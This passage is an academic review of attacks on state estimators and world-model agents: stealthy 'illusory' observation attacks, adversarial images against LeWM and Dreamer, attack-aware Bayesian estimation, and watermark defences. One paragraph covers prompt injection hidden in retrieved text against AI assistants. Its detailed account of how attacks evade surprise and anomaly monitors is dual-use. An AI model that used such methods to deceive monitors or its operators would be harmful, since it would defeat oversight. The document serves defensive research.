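A single false image makes the block appear to jump 17 pixels, which the model can't predict. If every image contains the same shift, the false block moves much as a real one would, and surprise rises far less. The check can't detect a false goal image, because the model makes no prediction to compare it with.

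The consistent attack is still far from stealthy by the definitions used in control theory. Its detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by at least 37 percentage points, while an attack that met Khazraei and Pajic's condition with g = 0.1 could exceed it by at most 10. But this attacker used only the encoder and did not try to reduce surprise. The attacker computed the perturbation for each image separately, which probably left small errors that vary from one image to the next. An attacker who also had the prediction network could penalise surprise directly.

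Tests that examine one inferred state at a time work well against cruder attacks. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied a chi-squared test to the internal features of networks that play Atari games. Half of the images were attacked, and the test correctly classified between 88 and almost 100 per cent of all images as attacked or normal. It did little better than guessing against mild random noise, which hardly changes the features. The attacks in this experiment pushed each network towards its worst action, whether or not the resulting features looked normal. The attack on LeWM aims to produce the embedding of a real scene, so this kind of test would have much less to detect.

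LeWM's training also includes a penalty, SIGReg, that keeps the embeddings close to a Gaussian distribution. SIGReg doesn't protect against these attacks because it constrains the overall distribution of embeddings, not how much each embedding changes when its image changes. When used as a detector, it flagged 49 to 100 per cent of normal batches with little movement.

### Making the whole sequence plausible

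Franzmeyer and colleagues had already studied attackers who do try to keep the sequence plausible. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, brought the statistical definition of stealth to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The attacker replaces the agent's observations to make its total reward as small as possible, subject to

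D(normal sequence ‖ attacked sequence) ≤ ε

A sequence contains all the observations and actions in an episode. The limit, ε, applies to the total divergence, not the divergence per step. The divergence is measured in the direction that Fang and colleagues recommend for detectors with a fixed false alarm rate. When ε is zero, the attack is strictly stealthy, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call it a perfect illusory attack.

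Their simplest example has one step and two possible states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state, which reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0. But A then appears two thirds of the time, which an agent that plays repeatedly could notice. The perfect illusory attacker shows B whenever the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. A still appears a third of the time, so the observations have their normal distribution. The expected reward is then 1/6, because the agent still sometimes observes the true state.

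For longer tasks, the attacker can start with a mirror image of the true initial state and simulate what would have happened from there under the agent's actual actions. This resembles the fictitious system in Bai and Gupta's strictly stealthy attack.

When ε is positive, the attacker is a reinforcement learning agent. The divergence is hard to compute, so the attacker is trained with a simpler penalty. This penalty is the squared difference between the new false observation and the observation predicted by the true dynamics from the previous false observation and the agent's last action. The penalty's weight increases whenever the average difference is too large, so the attacker in effect learns to keep the innovations small.

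Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on four simulated tasks. The detector used a learned model of the dynamics to score how unusual the observations were, then applied a cumulative-sum test with a 3 per cent false alarm rate per episode. The older attack in the table had the same limit on the size of each change as the learned illusory attack, but no limit on detectability. The perfect attack had no limit on the size of its changes.

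| Task | Reward without attack | Older attack: reward (detected) | Learned illusory attack: reward (detected) | Perfect illusory attack: reward (detected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −761 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

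Stealth limited the attacks' damage much more in some environments than in others. Even the perfect attack removed 94 per cent of the reward on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, but only 29 per cent on Hopper.

On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked episodes but about 3 per cent of normal ones, so the attacked episodes must have looked more regular than normal data. The zero detection rate therefore doesn't show that the attack was perfectly stealthy, because a test that also flagged unusually low scores might have caught some of these episodes.

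Ten graduate students also watched short videos of two of the tasks and marked those that didn't match the behaviour in an introductory video. They marked 34 per cent of the normal videos, 32 per cent of those with illusory attacks and more than 80 per cent of those with older attacks. The result shows that people can spot the older, cruder attacks, but a study of ten people is too small to prove that people can't spot illusory ones, especially since the students also marked a third of the normal videos.

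Later work has applied the idea to images. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against visual world-model agents, includes for comparison a version of the illusory attack that penalises the difference between each altered image and a prediction of the clean one. This limits the size of each departure, but a test of many images together could still detect the attack. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a similar problem with an attack on an agent that manages electricity use. The attacker kept each altered observation plausible by itself, but the time series as a whole still differed clearly from normal data.

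An agent that knows exactly how an attack works may be able to undo it. Lu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, points out that most earlier attacks were deterministic, so their victims could reverse them. The attack that flips the sign of every innovation has the same weakness, because an estimator that knew about it could flip the signs back. Lu's attacker instead alters the observations at random so that they contain little or no information about the true environment, and knowing how the attack works doesn't help the agent recover the lost information.

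### Errors that stay in memory

LeWM encodes each image separately, but many agents have a memory. Dreamer, a widely used type of world-model agent, has an internal state made up of h, which carries information from earlier steps, and z, which is random and reflects uncertainty about the present. At each step, the agent predicts a distribution for z, then revises it when the new image arrives. These are learned versions of the predict and update steps of a Bayesian filter, and they allow a false image to influence later decisions.

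*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests four agents of this type on 20 simulated tasks, including moving objects with a robot arm and balancing a pole. The attacker has full access to the agent and alters its camera images with one of five aims. The last column shows in how many of the 80 agent-task combinations each attack did the most damage.

| Attack | Aim | Most damaging in |
|---|---|---|
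| Value suppression | Lower the agent's estimate of its future reward | 32 |
| Policy entropy | Make the agent's actions more random | 28 |
| Policy divergence | Change the distribution of actions as much as possible | 12 |
| Latent drift | Move h and z as far as possible from their correct values | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | Make the revised distribution of z differ from the predicted one | 4 |

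None of the attacks is designed to avoid detection, apart from a limit on how much each pixel can change. The dynamics-consistency attack even maximises the kind of disagreement that a surprise monitor measures. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of how much damage the attacks can do, but not of whether they can do it undetected.

Zhang and colleagues also varied which images the attacker could alter. The next table gives the results for the original Dreamer agent on four tasks. Scores are averages over perturbations of up to 12 per cent of the brightness range, and 1 is the maximum.

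| Altered images | Random noise | Dynamics-consistency attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| First half of the episode | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Every second image | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Every fourth image | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth image | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Attacks in the first half did more damage than attacks in the second half, although they altered the same number of images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early errors persist in the agent's memory, h, after the attack stops. This is plausible, but an early attack can also knock over a pole or leave an arm in a bad position, which the agent must deal with for the rest of the episode. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but resetting the memory when the attack ends, while leaving the robot where it is, would.

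The errors don't last long if enough unaltered images arrive. When three unaltered images followed each false one, the attack did hardly more damage than noise. Unaltered images correct the internal state, much as unaltered readings correct a Kalman filter's estimate.

Compressing or smoothing the images before the agent uses them restored some of the lost performance, but less when the attacker took the processing into account. The processing helped least in pole balancing, probably because smoothing also blurs the thin pole the agent has to track.

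### Does the harm pass through the inferred state?

Latent drift moves the internal state as far as possible from its correct value, yet it was the most damaging attack in only 4 of 80 cases. Distance between internal states is a poor guide to harm, just as squared error was for decisions with a threshold. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the harm in these results passes through the corrupted state at all. Other parts of a system may use the same false image.

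In a Dreamer agent, the policy receives only h and z, so a deceptive measurement can affect its actions only by changing them. But h and z can change without representing a different physical situation. An attacker may give the agent a false belief about where an object is, or may find values of h and z that make the policy act badly. Either attack would lower the benchmark's scores.

Some systems also use the camera image in more than one place. Wang and colleagues describe experiments from *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*. In one robot system, directly corrupting the predicted futures had little effect on the task. In another, attacks on the images impaired planning, but restoring only the last image before each action recovered most of the performance, even though the scores of the candidate plans were still corrupted. The system uses that image both to choose actions and to refine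 predictions, so the experiment can't show which use caused the harm. It also covered only one task, with large perturbations.

The survey also describes the reverse case, an attack called BadWAM on models that produce predictions and actions together. It changed the actions enough to make tasks fail while the predicted futures stayed almost the same. A check of the predictions alone could miss such an attack.

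The LeWM experiments give the clearest evidence that a false state can cause the harm. The attacker chose a false pose, a separate network found that pose in the embedding, and the robot often pushed the block towards it. If the altered image had only disrupted planning, there would have been no reason for the block to end up near the attacker's target. An ordinary picture of the false goal also led to similar failure rates.

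Planners can also fail when the images are unaltered, because they search for the plan that the model scores highest, and that score may be too high. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studies this in publicly released world models by carrying out the plan from every round of a search. In one test, the final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that a plan from at least one round had solved. A failed plan is therefore not proof of an attack, and correcting the estimated state won't prevent every failure.

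### What the attacker needs

All of these attacks took place in simulation, and most assume an unusually well-informed attacker. In the illusory attacks, the attacker knows the true state and the system's dynamics, and the observations are lists of up to 17 numbers, not images. In the main *ARB4WM* tests, the attacker can use every internal quantity of the agent.

The attacker of LeWM needs less, and open weights make the most important part, the encoder, easy to get. Training a world model is expensive, so developers often reuse a public one. The attacker can then download the same encoder and prepare the attack in private. It is unclear how well the attack would work if a developer had retrained the encoder or kept it secret. The Dreamer experiments suggest that secrecy may not be enough. On one task, perturbations designed for one agent also severely damaged the other three. However, those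 agents had the same basic design and training procedure, and the perturbations were up to ten times larger than 4/255.

The attacker also has to get the false images into the system. Bhosikar and colleagues change the pixels digitally, after the camera has taken the picture, and haven't tested whether a physical object or projection would work too. For the camera attack, the attacker would need continuous access to the video and a good estimate of the true scene to render the false one. The researchers' separate network recovers positions accurately from normal embeddings, which suggests an attacker could obtain such an estimate. The goal-image attack is much easier because it requires only one altered file, which the attacker can prepare before the robot starts.

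## What should an estimator believe when it knows it may be deceived?

A naive estimator applies Bayes' rule with p(y | x), the probability of the readings y if the state is x and the sensor is honest. An attack-aware estimator also allows for the chance that an attacker chose the readings. Let α be the prior probability of an attack and σ the attacker's strategy, meaning the rule that turns true readings into false ones. The attack-aware belief is then proportional to

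p(x) × [(1 − α) p(y | x) + α p(y | x, σ)]

Here y stands for the whole series of readings, because an attack usually lasts longer than one step.

The formula is ordinary Bayesian inference, but σ, the attacker's strategy, is hard to determine. The attacker's best strategy depends on how the estimator will interpret the readings, which in turn should depend on the attacker's strategy. Game theory deals with this kind of circularity.

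### The game

The attacker chooses σ, which may be randomized. The estimator chooses a rule that turns the readings it receives into an estimate or an action u. The attacker sees the true readings and perhaps the state and the filter's design, while the estimator sees only the readings it receives and isn't told whether an attacker is present. The payoff is the expected loss E[L(x, u)], which the estimator is designed to keep small. The table shows three standard ways to complete this description, and a single game can combine them.

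| Game | Assumption | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The attacker gains exactly what the estimator loses | A saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy |
| Stackelberg | One side commits to a strategy first and the other side sees it | The leader's best strategy, given that the follower will make the best reply |
| Bayesian | Each side may be unsure about the other, for instance about whether an attacker exists | Strategies that do best on average, given each side's probabilities |

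The order of moves can matter a great deal. If a company publishes its filter, attackers can study it before they act, which makes the company a Stackelberg leader.

### Reversing signs when the estimator knows about it

In the lane-keeping example, suppose the sensor sends innovations, the attacker controls the whole channel, and the loss is the squared error. Let m be the estimate that a Kalman filter would compute from the true innovations. Its error x − m is uncorrelated with m, so the variance of the vehicle's position splits into two parts:

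5.263 = 4.666 (variance of m) + 0.597 (variance of the error)

If the attacker reverses every sign, a naive filter computes −m. Its error is x + m, which equals 2m + (x − m), so its mean squared error is 4 × 4.666 + 0.597 = 19.26. An estimator that knows about the reversal changes the signs back and recovers m, which has a mean squared error of 0.597.

Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin for each innovation and reverses the innovation's sign if the coin lands heads. Whatever number arrives, the true innovation is equally likely to be that number or its negative, so its expected value is zero. The estimate m is a weighted sum of past innovations, so its expected value is zero too. The estimator's best guess is therefore the centre of the lane, with an error of 5.263. The table gives the mean squared error for each pair of strategies.

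| Estimator | Honest channel | All signs reversed | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the data | 0.597 | 19.26 | 9.93 |
| Reverses the data | 19.26 | 0.597 | 9.93 |
| Ignores the data | 5.263 | 5.263 | 5.263 |

The value of the game is 5.263. The estimator can guarantee this error against any attack by ignoring the data, and the attacker can force at least this error on any estimator by tossing coins, even if the estimator knows about the coins. This agrees with Mo and Sinopoli, whose best estimator also ignores the measurements when the attacker can alter at least half of them. Coin tosses leave the distribution of the innovations unchanged, so the attacker can force this error while staying strictly stealthy.

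The estimator doesn't benefit from randomness, although the attacker needs it. If the estimator chose at random between trusting the data and reversing it, its average error would be 9.93. If it instead averaged the two resulting estimates, m and −m, its estimate would be zero and its error would be 5.263.

The coin tosses make the data useless for estimating the position, but a large innovation still suggests that the vehicle is far from the centre, on one side or the other. If an innovation of size 5 arrives after a run of average ones, the variance of the belief rises from 5.263 to about 13.3. A policy that could slow the vehicle down might use this information. An attacker could remove it by sending fresh random numbers instead.

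### One coin toss at the start

An estimator will rarely be certain that it is under attack. Suppose that, with probability α, an attacker takes over the channel before the first step and reverses the sign of every innovation from then on. The received data have the same distribution with or without the attack, so the probability of an attack stays at α however much data the estimator receives.

Let m now be the naive estimate from the received data. The correct estimate is m with probability 1 − α and −m with probability α, so the best estimate is the average:

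(1 − α)m + α(−m) = (1 − 2α)m

If the channel is honest, this estimate differs from the correct one by 2αm. If the attacker has reversed it, the difference is (2 − 2α)m. Averaging the squares and adding the unavoidable 0.597 gives

attack-aware error = 0.597 + 4.666 × 4α(1 − α)

naive error = 0.597 + 4.666 × 4α

| Probability of an attack | Naive error | Attack-aware error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
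| 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| 0.1 | 2.46 | 2.28 |
| 0.25 | 5.26 | 4.10 |
| 0.5 | 9.93 | 5.26 |

Knowing that attacks are possible helps an estimator little when they are rare. At α = 0.1, the attack-aware filter multiplies the naive estimate by 0.8, which raises the error on an honest channel from 0.60 to 0.78 and lowers the error under attack from 19.26 to 15.71. At α = 0.25, the naive filter is no better than one that ignores its sensor, while the attack-aware filter still benefits somewhat from the data.

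These two strategies form an equilibrium of the Bayesian game if α is at most one half and the attacker sees only the innovations and must preserve their distribution. The filter still moves its estimate in the direction of the received data, so reversing every sign remains the most damaging attack. If α exceeds one half, the attacker should sometimes leave the data unchanged, so that the overall chance of a reversal is one half. Otherwise the estimator could reduce its error by reversing the signs again.

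*Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (2026) considers an attacker who can reverse only some of the innovations. If the attacker picks each one at random with probability α, the best estimate and its error are the same as above.

The average (1 − 2α)m minimises squared error but can summarise the belief poorly. With α = 0.3 and m = 4, the average is 1.6, although the vehicle is almost certainly near 4 or near −4. The lane-keeping policy steers back when the chance of being over 3 units out on one side exceeds 10 per cent. With α = 0.1 and the full belief, it steers once m passes 2.06, only slightly later than the naive threshold of 2.01. If it used the average, 0.8m, as the centre of an ordinary Gaussian belief, it would not steer until m reached 2.51, when the true chance is already 24 per cent.

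### When the data contain evidence of an attack

Reversed signs are an extreme case, because the estimator can't learn anything about the attack from the data. Javidi, Kaspi and Tyagi, in *Gaussian Estimation under Attack Uncertainty*, study a case where it can. A sensor reports the exact value of a Gaussian state with variance 1, unless an attacker adds Gaussian noise whose variance lies in a known range. They prove that, for any given probability of an attack, exactly one estimator minimises the worst-case error. It is the Bayesian estimator for the least favourable prior, which is the distribution over noise variances that makes accurate estimation hardest.

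When an attack is certain or impossible, this estimator multiplies the reading by a constant. When an attack is possible but not certain, the paper's numerical results show that a nonlinear estimator does much better than multiplying by any constant. The table gives a simpler case, with a 1 per cent chance of an attack whose noise variance is known to be 50.

| Reading | Chance of an attack, given the reading | Best estimate | Estimate with the best constant factor |
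|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.93 | 2.67 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.20 | 6.67 |

The best estimator gives small readings more weight than large ones, much as filters built for outliers do. Under the sign-reversal attack, however, the size of a reading doesn't indicate whether it is deceptive, so the estimator has to shrink every estimate by the same factor.

An estimator with several sensors can keep a separate probability of attack for each one. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method that updates these probabilities whenever an anomaly detector raises alerts, with each result becoming the prior for the next step. One of its examples is a pole balancing on a cart, measured by a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial unit.

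How much an alarm tells the estimator depends on the attack. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 10 per cent and the detector has a 5 per cent false alarm rate. If the attack adds a constant bias of 2, the detector catches the first biased reading a quarter of the time, so an alarm at that reading raises the probability of an attack to 36 per cent. Once the bias has been present for a while, the alarm rate is only 5.5 per cent, and an alarm raises the probability to just 11 per cent. If the attack reverses the innovations, the alarm rate is the same as with no attack, so the probability stays at 10 per cent.

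A running belief about intent has also helped protect AI assistants that retrieve documents and use tools. In *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026) have a language model check each step of the assistant's work and keep a written summary of suspicious signs. The full defence cut the success rate of attacks hidden in retrieved text from 76.5 to 15.7 per cent. Without the summary, the success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher, because the checks could no longer combine weak evidence from different steps.

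### Persuading an estimator that knows the strategy

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow study a related game in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A sender commits to a rule for what to reveal about the state, and a receiver who knows the rule updates its belief and acts. In their main example, the prior probability of guilt is 30 per cent, and a judge convicts if the probability is at least 50 per cent after seeing the evidence. A prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates all guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50 per cent, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing both the prior and how the investigation was designed.

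The judge's beliefs still average to the prior, since 0.6 × 50 per cent + 0.4 × 0 = 30 per cent. This holds for any Bayesian who knows the sender's rule. Multiplying the belief p(x | y) by the probability of y gives the joint probability of x and y, and summing over all possible y gives the prior p(x).

An attacker can therefore prevent an informed estimator from learning the state, but can't shift its estimate in a chosen direction on average. The constant bias of 2 shifts the naive lane-keeping estimate by 1.87, whereas an estimator that knew about the bias would subtract it. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, by Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, shows that an attacker can move a naive Bayesian's belief towards a chosen target just by deleting and duplicating true observations.

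However, an attacker who can't bias the belief on average may still control the action. With no information, the lane-keeping belief gives a 9.5 per cent chance that the vehicle is over 3 units to the right, just under the policy's threshold for steering. An attacker who wants the vehicle never to steer therefore only has to make the data useless. The vehicle also never steers if the estimator ignores the data, which is its safest choice under squared error.

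An attacker who knows the position can also make the vehicle steer left about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent with an honest sensor. The attacker sends a warning whenever the vehicle is over 3 units to the right, and slightly less than 95 per cent of the rest of the time. Each warning raises the probability that the vehicle is that far right to just over 10 per cent, which is enough to make it steer left.

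In persuasion models, the receiver knows the rule the sender uses to choose signals, but real attackers don't announce theirs. In an equilibrium, the estimator still anticipates the attacker's strategy correctly, so its beliefs average to the prior. If it guesses the strategy wrong, its average belief may differ from the prior.

### Predicting the opponent without solving the whole game

To find an equilibrium, an analyst must specify what each side believes about the other, and usually assumes that both sides know this specification. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, call such common-knowledge assumptions unrealistic in security. They instead use adversarial risk analysis, which solves the problem for one side only and treats the opponent's choice as another uncertain quantity.

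For an estimator, the method has three steps:

1. Assign probabilities to what it doesn't know about the attacker, such as the attacker's aims, access and knowledge of the filter.
2. Draw many possible attackers from these distributions and work out each one's best attack.
3. Use the resulting distribution of attacks in place of σ in Bayes' rule.

The second step may require guessing what the attacker believes about the estimator, and so on. The analyst can stop at any level by assigning probabilities directly to the opponent's actions. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out that this also takes fewer judgements. With n players moving at once, the basic version needs n − 1 probability distributions, compared with n(n − 1) for a Bayesian game.

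Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, apply the method from the attacker's side. A hidden Markov model is a state-space model with a finite list of states and a finite list of possible observations. Its filter has the same predict and update steps as any Bayesian filter, with sums in place of integrals. The attacker can replace observations but doesn't know the model's exact probabilities, and each replacement may fail. The attacker maximises the expected value of

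w₁ × (benefit from the false inference) − w₂ × (cost of the changes)

In a small test model, replacing one well-chosen observation raised the probability of a false state from almost 0 to 0.8. Such attacks were the exception, and the results of changing many observations at random varied widely. A larger test used a model that labels the parts of speech in a 30-word text. When the attacker changed "six party talks" to "u.s. party talks", the probability that the changed word was a singular proper noun rose by 0.77.

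Caballero and colleagues use a naive decision-maker in these experiments and leave more robust inference to future work. Their results show what an attacker with imperfect knowledge can achieve, but not how well an attack-aware filter would resist such attacks.

### Inferring what the opponent believes

An opponent's current belief is hidden, but inverse filtering estimates it from the opponent's actions. The standard example is a drone that a hostile radar is tracking. The drone infers the radar's estimate of its position from its actual position and the radar's responses. Here the radar is the estimator, and the drone's operator may want to deceive it.

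In the lane-keeping example, consider an outsider who knows the vehicle's true position x and the filter's design, but not the sensor noise v. The filter's estimate follows

new m = 0.9(1 − K)m + Kx + Kv = 0.362m + 0.597x + 0.597v

This is another state-space model, with m as the latent state and x as a known input, so a second Kalman filter can track m. Even without seeing any actions, the outsider can estimate m with an error variance of 0.41. If the vehicle's actions reveal m with added noise of variance 1, the error variance falls to 0.28.

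Singh (2025), in *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in counter-adversarial systems*, extends the method to nonlinear systems. Most of these inverse filters assume both sides know the model exactly, but others learn it from data. In some simulations, the inverse filters worked well even when they assumed the wrong filter for the opponent. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (2020) allows the opponent's model to be wrong, which is realistic for a radar tracking an unfamiliar drone.

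An attacker can use inverse filtering to time an attack. In the FusionRipper attack on self-driving cars, the attacker did this informally, by watching for the car to stray from its lane before increasing the false offset. The defender can respond by making its actions less revealing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) covers both how to infer a radar's goals from its responses to a drone's manoeuvres and how a radar can hide those goals.

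### Keeping every state that fits

If there is a known limit on how far an attacker can move each reading, an estimator doesn't need to assign probabilities to attacks. It can instead keep a belief set, which contains every state consistent with the readings and actions so far. At each step it discards the states that are too far from the new reading, then computes which states could follow from those that remain.

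Suppose an attacker can shift a robot's reported position in a corridor by at most one cell. The robot receives a report of cell 4, so it must be in cell 3, 4 or 5. It then moves one cell to the right, so it must now be in cell 4, 5 or 6. If the next report is cell 4, only cells 4 and 5 remain possible. A report of cell 5 would have ruled out nothing. The set of possible positions therefore narrows less when the reports are honest or shifted by a constant amount than when the attacker keeps changing the shift.

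In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) test agents that use such belief sets. The agent has learned a value for each action in each state. Under the cautious rule, it finds each action's lowest value across the states in the belief set, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. The setting is a Stackelberg game in which the attacker trains against a fixed agent.

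In the main test, an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells. It loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching gold and loses 10 for reaching a bomb, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The table shows average scores over 500 training runs. The last column averages each run's lowest score, taken over 21 trained attackers and the case with no attack.

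| Agent | No attack | Attackers trained against its rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values, ordinary rule | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Cautious values, cautious rule | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Cautious values, ordinary rule | −15 | −690 | −976 |

Most of the protection came from applying the cautious rule during use rather than from cautious training. But the cautious agent scored worse with no attacker than the ordinary agent against attackers trained to defeat it. Without an attack, an average of 3.6 cells remained possible after each report, often including one next to the bomb, and the cautious agent ran out of time in 70 per cent of episodes. Under attack, the average number of possible cells fell to 2.5.

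Caution lowered the score without an attack by much less when the attacker's limit was small relative to the map. On a continuous version of the grid, the cautious agent scored 3.7 without an attack, and the ordinary agent scored 4.1. Against an attacker who searched for the most damaging false position at each step, the cautious agent scored 2.0 and the ordinary agent scored −20.8.

### Does the defender have to read the attacker's mind?

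The main objection to attack-aware estimation is that the defender has to guess the attacker's aims and knowledge, and guessing wrong may be worse than not guessing at all. In the lane-keeping example, an estimator that wrongly assumes a permanent reversal has an error of 19.26 instead of 0.597 when the channel is not under attack.

The damage comes from certainty more than from inaccuracy. If the estimator uses a probability α′ when the true one is α, its error exceeds the best achievable by

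18.66 × (α′ − α)²

A rough guess at the probability of this attack is good enough, provided it isn't close to 0 or 1 without good reason. For example, assuming 10 per cent when the truth is 5 per cent adds only 0.05 to the error.

Guessing the wrong kind of attack is a more serious problem, so several studies spread probability over many kinds. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender of a computer network samples beliefs an attacker might hold about where the protections are. The defender computes how an attacker would act on each belief, then places the protections to minimise the attacker's average success rate.

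In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) do something similar for models that predict labels from data. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs, which can mix several known attack methods with uncertain settings. The model can either use this distribution to infer the original input when an altered one arrives, or train on altered inputs in advance. Inferring the original takes a lot of computation, and for many realistic attacks the probabilities it requires have no formula. Training in advance avoids both problems, and in their experiments it also gave some protection against kinds of attack the distribution didn't include.

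The lane-keeping filter shows a modest version of this effect. With α = 0.1 it guards only against reversed signs, but it also reduces the error caused by a constant bias of 2, from 4.11 to 3.03, because shrinking the estimate towards the centre offsets part of the bias. Shrinking helps here because the true position is near the centre on average, so it wouldn't help with a random walk.

An estimator that uses belief sets doesn't have to guess the attacker's aims, but it must assume a limit on how large each of the attacker's changes can be. If the real attacker exceeds that limit, the set may no longer contain the true state. Ignoring the data requires no guess about the attacker, but the error is almost nine times the normal one.

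A defender can correct some wrong guesses through experience. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) includes the attacker's strategy in the belief update and lets the defender revise its conjectures during the game. But learning requires data that look statistically different under attack, and a strictly stealthy attack produces no such data. An estimator that receives only innovations can't learn how often an attacker reverses them, so it needs another source for its value of α, such as records of attacks on similar systems.

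## Which checks can expose an attack built to look normal?

A strictly stealthy attack produces data with the same distribution as normal data, so no test of those data alone can expose it, however long the test runs. The defender has to add something the attacker can't reproduce, such as a secret signal or a few readings that nobody can forge. Most attacks change the distribution slightly, though, and a better test of the same data may be enough to expose them.

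### A secret signal in the commands

The easiest way to produce normal-looking data is to replay old data. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop while the attack ran, according to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016).

An attacker can replay recorded readings without knowing anything about the system. In the lane-keeping example, the filter's predictions disagree with the replayed readings at first, but the filter follows those readings, so the mismatch shrinks to 36 per cent of its previous size at each step. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, gives the general rule that if the mismatch shrinks, the chi-squared test's alarm rate returns to normal, and if it grows, the test eventually detects the replay with certainty.

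Physical watermarking is a defence against replay attacks. Mo and Sinopoli proposed it in 2009, and Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli developed it in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (2015). The controller adds a small random number to every command and keeps a record of it. Genuine readings show the response to these numbers, so the controller can detect replayed readings, which show the response to older ones. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, compares the watermark to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends another to make sure the reply is fresh.

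The table shows the effect of a watermark in the lane-keeping example, assuming no other steering. Evidence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between attacked and normal innovations, for a test that uses the record of the watermark. Dividing 10 by the evidence per step gives roughly the number of steps needed to reduce the false alarm probability to e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000.

| Watermark variance | Variance of the vehicle's position | Average chi-squared statistic during a replay | Evidence per step | Steps to reach e⁻¹⁰ |
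|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 1.00 | 0 | Never |
| 0.1 | 5.79 | 1.09 | 0.024 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 7.89 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 78 |
| 1 | 10.53 | 1.93 | 0.27 | 37 |

The watermark is a known input to the filter, so the estimates are as accurate as before. However, the watermark makes the vehicle wander further from the centre of its lane. When Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a system of four water tanks, their watermarks raised the control cost by 10 to 100 per cent.

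There are several ways to make watermarking disturb control less. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues limit how often the controller adds a watermark, using two thresholds on the estimated probability of an attack. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe a version that doesn't change the commands. Each sensor passes its readings through a secret filter and the controller reverses the filtering, so control is unaffected when there is no attack. If the filter's settings have changed since the attacker recorded the data, reversing the current filter distorts the replayed readings.

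A watermark can also expose innovations whose signs an attacker has reversed, even though they have exactly the same distribution as genuine ones. If the sensor's own filter has no access to the watermark, each innovation it sends contains a response to the watermark. The remote estimator can calculate this response and subtract it without losing accuracy. Reversing the innovations gives the response the wrong sign. With a watermark variance of 0.1, the estimator collects 0.093 of evidence per step and reaches e⁻¹⁰ in about 110 steps. If the attacker reverses a random half of the innovations, it takes about 430 steps.

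However, a watermark tests only whether the readings respond to the commands. An attacker who adds a constant bias to genuine readings leaves that response intact, as does one who subtracts a growing offset from them to make an unstable system diverge. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that watermarking fails whenever the attack's effect on the innovations doesn't depend on the commands.

Watermarking also fails if the watermark is no longer secret. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) proves that the chi-squared test can't detect a replay by an attacker who estimates the watermark exactly. This attacker has to read the commands as well as the sensor data, so the defender must protect both channels. The paper proposes using several watermarks to make the estimation harder.

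*Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) describes tests with a stronger guarantee. If the actuators are not compromised, only attacks that add a signal of zero average power to the readings can stay undetected. But the average is taken over unlimited time, so any attack that ends after a minute has zero average power.

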